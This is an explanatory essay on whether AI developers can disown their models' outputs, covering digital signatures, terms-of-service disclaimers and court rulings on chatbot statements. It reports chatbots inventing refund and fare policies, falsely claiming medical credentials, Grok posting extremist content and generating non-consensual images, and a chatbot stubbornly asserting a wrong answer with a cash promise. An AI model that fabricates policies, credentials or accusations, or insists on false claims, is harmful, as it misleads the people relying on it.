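# Should AI developers be unable to disown what their models say and do?

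## What it means to disown a model's words

A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. Companies use such models to answer customers' questions, draft documents and, increasingly, act through other software. Sometimes the output (anything a model produces in use) is false or harmful, and a person who relied on it wants the company behind it to take responsibility. The company may refuse, either by disputing that the model produced the output or by accepting that it did and arguing that someone else is responsible. Cryptographers say a record has non-repudiation when its maker cannot credibly deny having made it. Whether AI companies should have to issue such records depends first on which of their denials a record could disprove.

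Most people who want to show what a chatbot wrote now rely on a screenshot. In 2023 the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, part of Harvard Law School's library, demonstrated how little a screenshot proves. Its article quoted a sentence from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on why signed records of AI output matter, and included a screenshot of the exchange. A second screenshot showed the same question with a different answer: "I don't know ... It doesn't, maybe?" The author had changed the text in the browser before taking the second screenshot. This takes almost no skill, because a browser holds its own copy of each page and lets anyone retype the words. The fake has the right fonts and layout because the rest of the page is real.

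Asking the chatbot the same question again doesn't help much either. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so one prompt can give many answers. Panza points out in *We need OpenAI to digitally sign their API responses* that a user who cannot reproduce an answer cannot convince anyone else that they received it. As a fallback, Panza considers having the company disclose the random seed so that others can rerun the exchange, but notes that the company could change the model in the meantime.

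Google ran into this problem in May 2024, soon after it began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States. Screenshots of absurd and dangerous summaries spread online. Google replied in a post, *AI Overviews*, that many of the screenshots were fake and that summaries giving dangerous answers about dogs left in cars, smoking in pregnancy and depression "never appeared". It conceded that others were real, including one that drew on a satirical article about eating rocks. Google encouraged anyone who saw the screenshots to run the search themselves. But the same post describes more than a dozen changes that Google had just made to the feature, some of which restricted when a summary would appear at all. Google may well have been right about every fake, but outsiders had to take its word for it, because a search run after those changes could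 not show what the system had returned before them.

### A refund, and the three parties to it

In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an online shop's chatbot whether she can still return a $300 coat she bought in a sale six weeks ago. The chatbot replies that she can have a full refund within 60 days, but the shop's written policy allows 30 days and excludes sale goods. She sends the coat back, the shop refuses to refund her, and she produces a screenshot of the chatbot's reply.

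The shop has four ways to disown the promise. It can deny that the chatbot wrote it. It can admit that the chatbot wrote it but argue that the words were not the shop's, because no employee wrote or approved them. It can blame the customer, arguing that what she typed caused the answer. Or it can point to a warning under the chat window not to rely on the replies. A lawyer might plead all four as alternatives, and each requires different evidence.

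More than one company may make these denials. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. The deployer is the business that puts the model in front of users. Here, the deployer is the shop and the user is the customer. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. In the refund case, the three parties are separate, and each contributed to the chatbot's reply. The developer's training produced a model that gives a fluent, obliging answer whether or not it has the facts. The shop wrote the chatbot's instructions and may have loaded an old returns page. The customer chose and worded the question.

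These contributions combine in the context, which is everything the model receives before it answers. The context includes earlier turns of the conversation and the system prompt, which contains instructions from the developer or deployer that the user usually cannot see. If the shop's system prompt told the chatbot to keep customers happy and never refuse a return outright, the promise looks like the shop's doing. If instead the customer began by asking for a story about the most generous shop in the world, and cropped that request out of her screenshot, her claim is much weaker, even though the chatbot's reply is the same.

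According to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab, a signed record could show which model produced a text and when, what prompt the model received, whether the original response triggered a safeguard, and whether the exchange stood alone or was part of a longer one. The lab also suggested that businesses building on another company's model could add their own signed statements about what they had changed. In the refund case, the developer could then vouch for the text that left its servers, and the shop could vouch for any changes it made before displaying it.

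### What a digital signature adds

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If someone changes "60 days" to "50 days" in the refund reply, the hash changes completely, and with a good method nobody can in practice find another text with the same hash. But a hash alone shows only that two copies match. The customer could also compute one from a forged reply.

To show where the text came from, the shop needs a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps one key secret and publishes the other. The shop's computer uses the hash and the secret key to calculate a code, called a digital signature, and sends it with the reply. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the text and was made with the matching secret key, without learning the secret key.

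Signatures can provide three properties that are easy to confuse. Authenticity means that the text comes from the party it appears to come from. Integrity means that nobody has altered it since. Non-repudiation means that an outsider can verify both, and IEEE's *Non-repudiation* entry specifies that this outsider need not trust either party. If the shop and the customer shared a secret password for stamping messages, the customer would know that a stamped reply came from the shop because she hadn't stamped it herself, but a judge couldn't rule out that she had. A secret key that only the shop holds solves this problem. Signatures do not keep the conversation private, according to the *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

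All of this assumes that the signatures remain hard to forge. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in NIST's newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic has also described an attack that a researcher developed with one of its models. The attack halves the effective key size of HAWK, a signature scheme still under consideration as a future standard. Neither result makes signatures useless as evidence. But a dispute over a refund or an injury can arise years after the conversation, and a company that wants its records to be credible then will have to choose its signature scheme carefully and perhaps re-sign old records under a new one.

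Engineers and lawyers also mean different things by non-repudiation. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, a reference work for writers of internet standards, separates the two. Technical non-repudiation is the assurance that, if the public key validates a signature, the matching secret key must have made it. Legal non-repudiation concerns how well one can establish who held or controlled that secret key. The shop could therefore accept that its key made a signature but argue that a thief had stolen the key or that a contractor had used it without authority. Shirey accepts this, and describes non-repudiation as a service that cannot stop anyone from denying a message but supplies evidence for the dispute that follows.

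Official definitions have not always been this precise. NIST's *non-repudiation* page collects about a dozen. The one from the current digital signature standard covers only verifying that data is intact and came from whoever holds the secret key, but another is "The inability to deny responsibility for performing a specific act," which no key can guarantee. Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, lists defenses that remain even when everyone agrees that the signature is genuine, including mistake, duress, incapacity and another law that invalidates the document. The column also describes a 1995 Utah statute that required courts to presume that a person whose certified digital signature appeared on a document intended to be bound by it. Critics pictured a grandmother losing her house because of a weak password, and Utah later repealed the law.

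Someone who relies on a disputed paper signature normally has to prove it genuine. McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, objected that the engineers' definition shifts this burden onto the supposed signer, who may have no way of showing that malicious software stole the key. That is a serious worry for people who sign things on home computers. It seems much weaker when an AI company signs and its customer relies on the signature, because the company chooses the hardware that guards the key and keeps the logs of who used it. The company could still claim the key was stolen, and would have a motive to if it regretted an output, but the claim would cast doubt on other records signed with the same key.

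### What would answer each denial

If the shop denies that its chatbot promised a refund, a signed record nearly settles the dispute. The customer can produce the question, the reply and the time, all signed by the shop, and the shop can then only claim that its key was stolen or misused. Without such a record, the best evidence is the shop's server log, which the shop could alter. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a similar dispute, in which a user sues over a harmful output, the provider denies having generated it, and a third party checks who is right.

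The benefit to companies is less certain. Panza hoped that signatures would also let OpenAI disprove fake screenshots, and companies would have reason to welcome that. Willison, in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, says he has heard that model providers talk internally about "screenshot attacks", bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing picture. But a missing signature is evidence against a screenshot only if the company signs every reply and users can easily keep the signatures. Otherwise, the screenshot could come from an honest customer who lost the signature.

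If the shop blames the customer, the relevant evidence is the rest of the context. A signed record of the whole conversation would show whether she had earlier asked the chatbot to play a part, which a record of only her last question and the reply would not. Even the full record might not include the system prompt. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of models that companies host for others, states that its signature ties a request to an output but does not prove that there was no hidden prompt, that a particular model ran, or that the output is true.

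Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, blamed a user in this way in October 2024. Megan Garcia had sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had exchanged romantic and sexual messages with one of its chatbots. According to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, the company's head of trust and safety said that the boy had rewritten some of the replies, and that the most sexually graphic ones were his words and not the character's. The service does let users edit replies, but the claim rested on the company's own investigation. When two Texas families sued in December, their lawyers said that none of the chat logs they cited had been edited. Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the service labels any reply that a user changes as "edited". The label helps, but the company's own software applies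 it. If the company had signed each reply as the model generated it, and each edit separately, an outsider could have told the two apart. A court would still have had to decide how much the editing mattered, since the company had built the feature and offered it to teenagers.

If the shop relies on its warning, it needs to show what the notice said, where it appeared on the screen and whether it was there that day. Companies revise these notices. Character.AI told CBS News in October 2024 that it would reword its own, and by December the line under the chat box included "Treat everything it says as fiction." A signed record of both the notice and the reply would settle the wording and the date, but not whether the warning was good enough. Laurie Segall, whose media company tested Character.AI, told CBS News that its psychologist character often claimed to be a trained medical professional,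 despite a disclaimer on each chat that everything the characters said was made up. A record can show both the disclaimer and the claim that contradicts it, but a judge has to decide how much weight to give each. The shop's customer would similarly argue that a specific promise of 60 days undercuts a general notice that replies may contain errors.

A signed record cannot refute the shop's claim that the words, though genuine, were not its own. The customer would do better to rely on the page that invited her to ask about returns, the shop's terms of sale and the law on when a business is responsible for what its systems tell people. The shop's signature shows only that this output appeared. A court reporter who certifies a transcript does not adopt the testimony, and the shop could state on every record that it signs as a record-keeper and makes no promise. The same limit applies in disputes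 between companies. Google, a co-defendant in the Texas case, stressed that it is a separate company from Character.AI, although Michigan Public notes that Google had reportedly spent nearly $3 billion to rehire the founders and license the technology. A perfect log of every conversation would not show whether Google should be held responsible for them. That requires attribution, the legal step of treating an output as the statement or act of a particular person or company. Courts have begun to attribute outputs to businesses whose chatbots invent policies, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

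## How developers disclaim what their models produce

Developers make most of the shop's arguments in advance, in the terms people accept when they open an account. Those terms make users responsible for output, warn them not to rely on it, and separate it from the company's own opinions. Developers still acknowledge that the model wrote the words. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbids users to pass output off as human work. SpaceXSI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a similar rule in its *Terms of Service* (2026), which requires users to credit the service when they use its output. Elon Musk founded SpaceXSI as xAI and has since renamed it (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

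### What consumers agree to

OpenAI's terms took effect on January 1, 2026, and SpaceXSI last updated its terms on October 27, 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) date from October 8, 2025. The three documents have a similar structure but differ in how much they require of an ordinary user.

| Clause | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of output | User | User | User |
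| User is responsible for | Input and output | Input and the model's actions | Input, output and the model's actions |
| Reliance on output | Not as "a sole source of truth" | Not without independent confirmation | Not "as the truth" |
| Warranty | None ("as is") | None ("as is") | None ("as is") |
| Most the company will pay | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater, except for willful misconduct or gross negligence |
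| Who must cover the company's legal losses | Businesses and organizations | All users | All users |

Owning the output benefits someone drafting a novel, but OpenAI also makes the user responsible for ensuring that the output breaks no law, which is hard to do when the model has invented a claim about a stranger. OpenAI and Anthropic give the user only whatever rights they have, "if any", and only as between the company and the user, so the arrangement does not bind a person whom the output defames and who never agreed to it. SpaceXSI's definition of output also excludes "system metadata and logs", and the company reserves usage data for itself, so it keeps the records that could show where the output came from.

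The clauses about the company's views do not disown all output. OpenAI warns of "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive Output that does not represent OpenAI's views", and SpaceXSI uses the same wording with its own name. Google's 2023 terms for generative AI had a similar line. Read literally, this wording applies only to bad output and leaves open whose view a correct answer expresses. Anthropic warns only that outputs may contain content "inconsistent with Anthropic's views".

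The caps on damages have a greater effect. If courts enforce them, someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI, $240 from SpaceXSI in most cases, and $120 from Anthropic. A free user could recover at most $100, however large the loss. Anthropic prints its limits in capitals and says this is "to make sure that you see it".

The last row of the table concerns indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses. Anthropic and SpaceXSI ask every user for one, so a person who published a defamatory answer could in principle have to pay the developer's lawyers as well as their own.

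All three companies concede that local law may override these clauses. SpaceXSI gives European consumers better terms. It accepts responsibility for losses that its own breach caused or that it could reasonably have foreseen, so the same answer from Grok could cost the company more in Europe than in the United States.

The disclaimers have broadened as models have begun to act through other software. In April 2026, the paragraph on user content in xAI's *Terms of Service* made users responsible for input and output. By October, the company had added "Agentic Actions", which include sending messages and dealing with banks, and disclaimed all liability for them as far as the law allows. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for whatever the company's agents, called dots, do and buy on their behalf. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, recorded that clause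 on September 30, 2026.

### Warnings on the screen

Few people read terms of use, so most users see the disclaimer as small print near the text box. In 2025, ChatGPT's read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had similar lines. Google also put a similar warning at the bottom of its AI Overviews, where readers might have to expand the summary to see it. These warnings all imply that the answer is usually right, so they are much weaker than Character.AI's instruction to treat everything as fiction. Their wording also stays the same whether someone asks for a synonym or a drug dose.

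OpenAI puts its more specific warnings in its service terms, where it describes its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". In the same document, it tells customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to rely primarily or solely on output when making decisions about patients.

A company also has to show people its terms clearly enough for them to agree, and judges ruled twice in 2026 that xAI had not. In August a federal judge in California found that neither Grok's sign-up screen nor its chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms (Law360, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*). In October Judge Noël Wise reached the same conclusion about the page where Devin Rose had opened a free account in March 2025. Rose was suing over subscription charges, and xAI wanted to move the case to private arbitration (Bot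 Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action*, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, calls an earlier loss on this issue "embarrassing".

Neither dispute was about anything Grok wrote. But the document that sets out where users can sue also disclaims the model's output, so a user who never agreed to the clauses on where to sue may not have agreed to the disclaimers either. It is a separate question whether a warning defeats the claim of someone who did see it.

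### Disowning particular answers

When a model's answer makes the news, companies often blame the question. In the May 2024 post where it disputed fake screenshots of AI Overviews, Google also complained of nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors. It noted that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshot of that search spread. The searches may well have been contrived, but Google was still able to change the feature so that fewer nonsensical searches would trigger a summary.

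The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and presented examples of OpenAI's models reproducing its articles almost word for word. In January 2024 OpenAI said that the newspaper had "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by including long excerpts from the articles. The next month it told the court that the Times had paid someone to hack its products. The newspaper's lawyer replied that it had simply used those products to look for copied work. In 2025 the judge let the main copyright claims proceed. OpenAI had objected to what the Times typed and how many attempts it needed. To settle that dispute, the court would have needed a record of the failed attempts as well as signed copies of the successful ones.

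OpenAI relied on its terms of use in the Raine case. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued the company that August over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI answered in November that Adam's misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm. It pointed to terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, prohibited getting around safeguards, and had users accept output at their "sole risk". OpenAI has kept all three provisions in its 2026 terms. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to behave. OpenAI argued that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court transcripts under seal. A signature on those transcripts would have added little, because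 the two sides were disputing who was responsible for the conversations.

xAI blamed its own systems for two failures in 2025. In May, Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt and did not name the person who made it. It promised to publish its system prompts, review changes to them and monitor Grok around the clock. In July, Grok praised Hitler and, as Novak (2026), in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, recalls, called itself MechaHitler. xAI apologized and blamed a code update that had made Grok echo extremist posts for 16 hours. It stressed that the update was independent of the underlying language model.

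In these explanations, xAI conceded that Grok wrote the posts. In May it said that it had not intended them, and in July that its model was not the cause. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025), a law journal post, was skeptical and argued that Grok still seemed to have few internal guardrails. Publishing the system prompts helped outsiders somewhat, but they could not confirm that Grok was running on the published version.

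Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) recounts how, starting at the end of 2025, Grok generated pictures that undressed people, some of them children, or put them in bikinis without their consent. A user then asked Grok to write an apology. Grok's account posted one expressing deep regret, and several news outlets reported that Grok had apologized. When another user asked for a defiant non-apology, Grok wrote that too, as Ars Technica pointed out in criticizing the coverage. xAI itself sent reporters an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies". Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

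The reporters' confusion was partly understandable, because xAI had posted its own apology from the same Grok account in July 2025. Readers could tell the company's statements from Grok's output if xAI signed each with a different key, although a clear byline would do much the same. xAI acted on Musk's warning in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was the first such case, and that xAI was also facing suits in which plaintiffs argued the opposite.

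### The case for disclaiming output

Developers have good reasons for some of these disclaimers. A model can answer the same question in many ways, so a company can test it extensively and still not know what it will write next. The answer also depends heavily on what the user writes. Someone who asks for a tyrant's speech, or for the best case for a policy they oppose, wants text that does not express the company's views. If the law treated every output as the company's own statement, developers would have to refuse many harmless requests of this kind.

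No one can check a model's answers in advance, as an editor checks an article, because users expect replies within seconds and often only the user knows what the answer is for. If developers were fully liable for every error, they might stop their models from answering any medical or legal questions, including those from people who cannot afford a professional.

These arguments justify disowning the opinions in a speech that a user requested, but they do much less to justify a $100 limit on liability for losses caused by a false statement of fact. A developer cannot predict any single answer, but it can measure how often its model gets drug doses wrong, and it decides whether to release the model anyway. Users also differ greatly in how much they contribute to a false answer. The refund customer asked a plain question about returns, yet a blanket disclaimer treats her the same as someone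 who spent an hour coaxing the chatbot into a ridiculous promise.

### What business customers get

Developers do accept responsibility to business customers for one kind of harmful output. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the model's outputs or training data violate someone's intellectual property, and will pay what a court awards. Anthropic's usual limit on liability, 12 months' fees, does not apply to this promise. OpenAI makes a similar promise to large organizations and to businesses that build its models into their own software. In a May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI also agreed not to materially weaken that promise without the customer's written consent. In May 2026, ConductAtlas found an indemnity for intellectual property claims in xAI's business terms.

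Developers can take on the risk of copyright claims even though infringing output is as variable as any other output, depends as much on the prompt, and gets no more review in advance. This is probably because they choose the training data, run the filters and can spread the cost across many customers. They also limit the risk with exclusions. OpenAI will not pay if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored a filter, altered the output, or had no right to use the material it entered. Anthropic likewise excludes claims that arise from a customer's inputs or modifications. Each exclusion depends on what happened in a particular exchange, and a signed record of the prompt, the settings and the original output would settle whether several of them apply. A developer facing a large copyright claim might want that record as much as its customer does.

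Businesses get no comparable promise about false or dangerous answers. In the 2025 agreement, OpenAI makes them "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses exclude all liability for losses from output unless the agreement expressly provides otherwise. Anthropic also requires its customers to tell their own users to check facts independently, and SpaceXSI requires its customers to impose terms at least as protective of SpaceXSI as its own. The notice under the shop's chat window may be there because the developer required it. Business customers also indemnify OpenAI against claims about the applications they build. If the shop had built its chatbot on OpenAI's models and the customer sued OpenAI over her $300 coat, the shop might have to pay OpenAI's costs.

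A business's choice of service also affects what evidence survives. SpaceXSI normally deletes business customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, but offers to delete them within an hour after the model finishes its answer. It warns customers who choose this option that it cannot recover the text, even under subpoena, and that they must keep any copies they need. If the shop chose it and kept no copies, the customer's screenshot might be the only record of the promised refund.

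## When courts treat a chatbot's words as the company's own

Even if the shop in the refund case accepts that its chatbot promised a refund and that the customer never agreed to a disclaimer, it can still argue that the chatbot's words were not its own. Courts in Canada, Germany and China have considered versions of this argument since 2024. It has failed for businesses that put a chatbot on their own website to answer customers. German courts disagree about AI summaries in search results, and a Chinese court released a company from a promise its model had made.

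### Chatbots on a business's own website

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already traveled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that passengers could not claim it after traveling. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused the refund.

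*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, is the best-known ruling on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot says. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because companies are routinely responsible for what their staff tell customers.

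Even with the chatbot's words attributed to Air Canada, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. Air Canada said that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but did not explain why customers should check one part of the site against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

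The case is a limited guide for other companies, for two reasons. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff but never produced them, so Rivers did not have to decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. And small-claims decisions like this one do not bind other courts.

A German court considered a fuller version of the argument in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers laser, hyaluronic acid and Botox treatments. Its two managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on the company's website said yes and offered an appointment. In reply to two similar questions, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine and then in aesthetic treatments. Neither man had completed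 specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

Aesthetify admitted that the answers were wrong but denied that they were its own conduct. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, without a human deciding any particular answer. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. Finally, it said that an outside firm had built the chatbot using only Aesthetify's web pages, which did not contain the false claim.

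The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this. German unfair competition law covers any conduct by which a business promotes its services, and the court held that this includes using software. It relied on a 2021 decision by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which took the same view of a program that assembled contracts from users' answers. Aesthetify's chatbot might compose its replies more freely than that program, but in both cases the company had decided to offer the software and let it respond without human involvement.

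The court's best evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot was the company's response to the association's complaint. Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off, then told it to respond neutrally to questions containing "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter to block that word in its answers. These repairs show that Aesthetify could stop a known error. They are much weaker evidence that it could have predicted the error, since blocking one word does not make the rest of the chatbot's answers more accurate. But the court was not deciding whether Aesthetify had been careless, and only had to find enough control to call the chatbot the company's tool.

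The court banned the three descriptions, set a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 toward the cost of the association's warning letter. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a case note by the law firm CMS, lists the judgment as not final as of June because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on an Oxford law blog, Vetrugno expects the higher court to revisit the question.

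DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Canadian and German rulings as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static web pages. That seems right for statements like these, because each company was the obvious authority on its subject. One wrote the fare rules and the other employed the doctors.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

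Search engines mostly pass on what other people have published, so German courts have treated search companies as indirect contributors to any harm in their results. The companies must act only after someone alerts them to an obvious violation. In May 2026, Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) had to decide whether Google's AI Overviews deserved the same protection.

The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the house's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). In January 2026 that search twice produced an overview beginning with "Yes". One said that the business was known for dubious practices, and the other that there were signs of scams. The overviews connected the publishers with unrelated companies, described how the supposed scams worked and advised readers on what to do. The first source given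 in both was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyer emailed Google a complaint on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form. The publishers filled in the form, but a search on February 10 still returned a similar text. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

The publishers first had to show the court that the overviews had appeared. They produced emails with the texts attached and a printout of a full results page. That was enough for interim proceedings, in which a claimant only has to make the facts credible. The court left open whether Google could plead that it did not know what its own system had displayed. The main dispute was about whose statements the overviews were.

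The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. They answered the question in new wording, under headings found in none of the sources, whereas ordinary search results consist of links and short excerpts. Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court gave particular weight to claims in the overviews that no linked page made, including the connection with the other companies and an accusation that the publishers often changed names. It also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy, because they could not sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some checking to disprove.

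Google relied on a 2018 Federal Court of Justice ruling that search engines have no general duty to check what they find. That court had reasoned that people cannot use the internet without search engines and that a search company has no contact with the authors of the pages it lists. The Munich court found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. People can manage without them because the links already make the information usable, and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone.

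At the hearing, Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German press law takes the same approach to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. If a headline makes a complete and false statement, a correction inside the paper does not remove liability. The overviews also made complete statements, and nothing in them suggested they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. A prominent warning might have answered the court's point about unreliability, but it would also have made the feature less useful by giving users more reason to check the links.

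Some of the contested statements were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than facts, but the court gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm had produced them and no person held them. Google was therefore responsible as a speaker but not fully protected as one. I'd be inclined to call that inconsistent if the court had treated the overviews as Google's beliefs, but it treated them mainly as part of a commercial service.

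The publishers lost on two statements. The first, in one overview, was that they worked with a debt collection company. The court held that this was not damaging enough to make Google prove it true, so the publishers had to prove it false, and their affidavit did not address it. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained this claim. Readers might at most have inferred it, and the court would not ban an inference. Google did have to prove the more damaging factual claims true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough.

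The court prohibited the remaining statements, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and made Google pay 80% of the court fees. Google objected that the texts no longer appeared. The court replied that Google's algorithms might produce them again and that the company had not signed a binding promise to prevent this. The injunction is preliminary and can be appealed. Xpert.Digital reported in June that Google intended to do so.

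The court held that, after a complaint, Google's duty to check an overview extends beyond obvious violations. It did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the intellectual property firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. That duty would affect more of their daily work, because every plausible complaint would require a person or system to compare an overview with its sources.

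### The Berlin ruling and two earlier cases

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) took a different view of the same feature. A perfume company had objected to answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. When users asked for "scent twins", cheap imitations of branded perfumes, Google's AI named the brands and linked to sellers of the imitations. The company argued that Google was using its trademarks to advertise the imitations.

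EU trademark law applies only if the defendant itself uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The Berlin court held that Google did neither. In its view, a reasonably attentive user understands that the overviews are "a new search result format" that summarizes other people's pages, and Google does not have to distance itself from them. It also held that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what third parties had published. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete. The court dismissed the application and ordered the perfume company to pay the costs.

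The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* criticizes the finding on influence because Google chooses the model, sets its parameters and decides how answers look. Google's changes to the feature after the 2024 screenshots support that criticism. The finding is easier to defend if it means only that Google did not steer users toward particular perfume sellers, because the perfume company offered no evidence that the AI favored Google's advertisers.

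Lawyers disagree about how far the two rulings conflict. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that they are not necessarily contradictory, because the Berlin answers largely matched the search results while the Munich ones contained invented claims. Grünecker sees markedly different views of a search company's role in the rulings and finds Berlin's closer to the traditional European distinction between publishers and intermediaries. The outcomes are compatible, but the two courts disagree about how ordinary people read an overview. Berlin's reasoning would be hard to extend to an invented accusation, because Google would have no third-party content to pass on.

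Two regional courts had already considered AI output in September 2025. According to PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, the Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business. However, it dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview was not false. The Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement by Grok that taxpayers funded Campact, a German campaign group. Like the Munich court, it relied on personality rights, which in Germany protect the reputations of organizations as well as people. Vetrugno describes the Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich rulings as converging, but does not include Berlin among them.

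### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, ruled for an AI developer in January 2026. According to Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, a user asked the developer's app about university admissions in June 2025, and it gave the wrong address for a campus. The app insisted that it was right, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue in the same court. The user then sued the developer, which also ran the app.

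The Hangzhou court held that the promise did not bind the company. It reasoned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's agent or representative, so its promise did not express the company's intention. Air Canada had lost partly because its chatbot was not a separate legal entity, which made the chatbot's words to Moffatt the airline's own. Courts can therefore agree that a chatbot is not a person and still reach different conclusions about whether the company must answer for its words.

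The wrong address raised the separate issue of fault. Liang explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service rather than a product, so strict product liability does not apply and a claimant has to show that the provider was at fault, not just that the model made an error. So far, providers have won when they could show prominent, repeated warnings and reasonable technical safeguards, such as having the model look up documents before it answers. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

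### Why the results differ

The companies in these cases had different roles and faced different legal claims, which explains much of the variation.

| Ruling | Company's role | Legal claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, 2024 | Deployer | Negligent misrepresentation | C$812.02 to the customer |
| Frankfurt, 2025 | Developer and deployer | Unlawful obstruction | Dismissed, as the overview was not false |
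| Hamburg, 2025 | Developer and deployer | Personality rights | Order against xAI |
| Hangzhou, 2026 | Developer and deployer | Damages for a wrong answer and a broken promise | Dismissed; final |
| Hamm, 2026 | Deployer | Misleading commercial practice | Injunction; appeal allowed |
| Munich, 2026 | Developer and deployer | Personality rights | Mostly granted; preliminary |
| Berlin, 2026 | Developer and deployer | Trademark and unfair competition | Dismissed |

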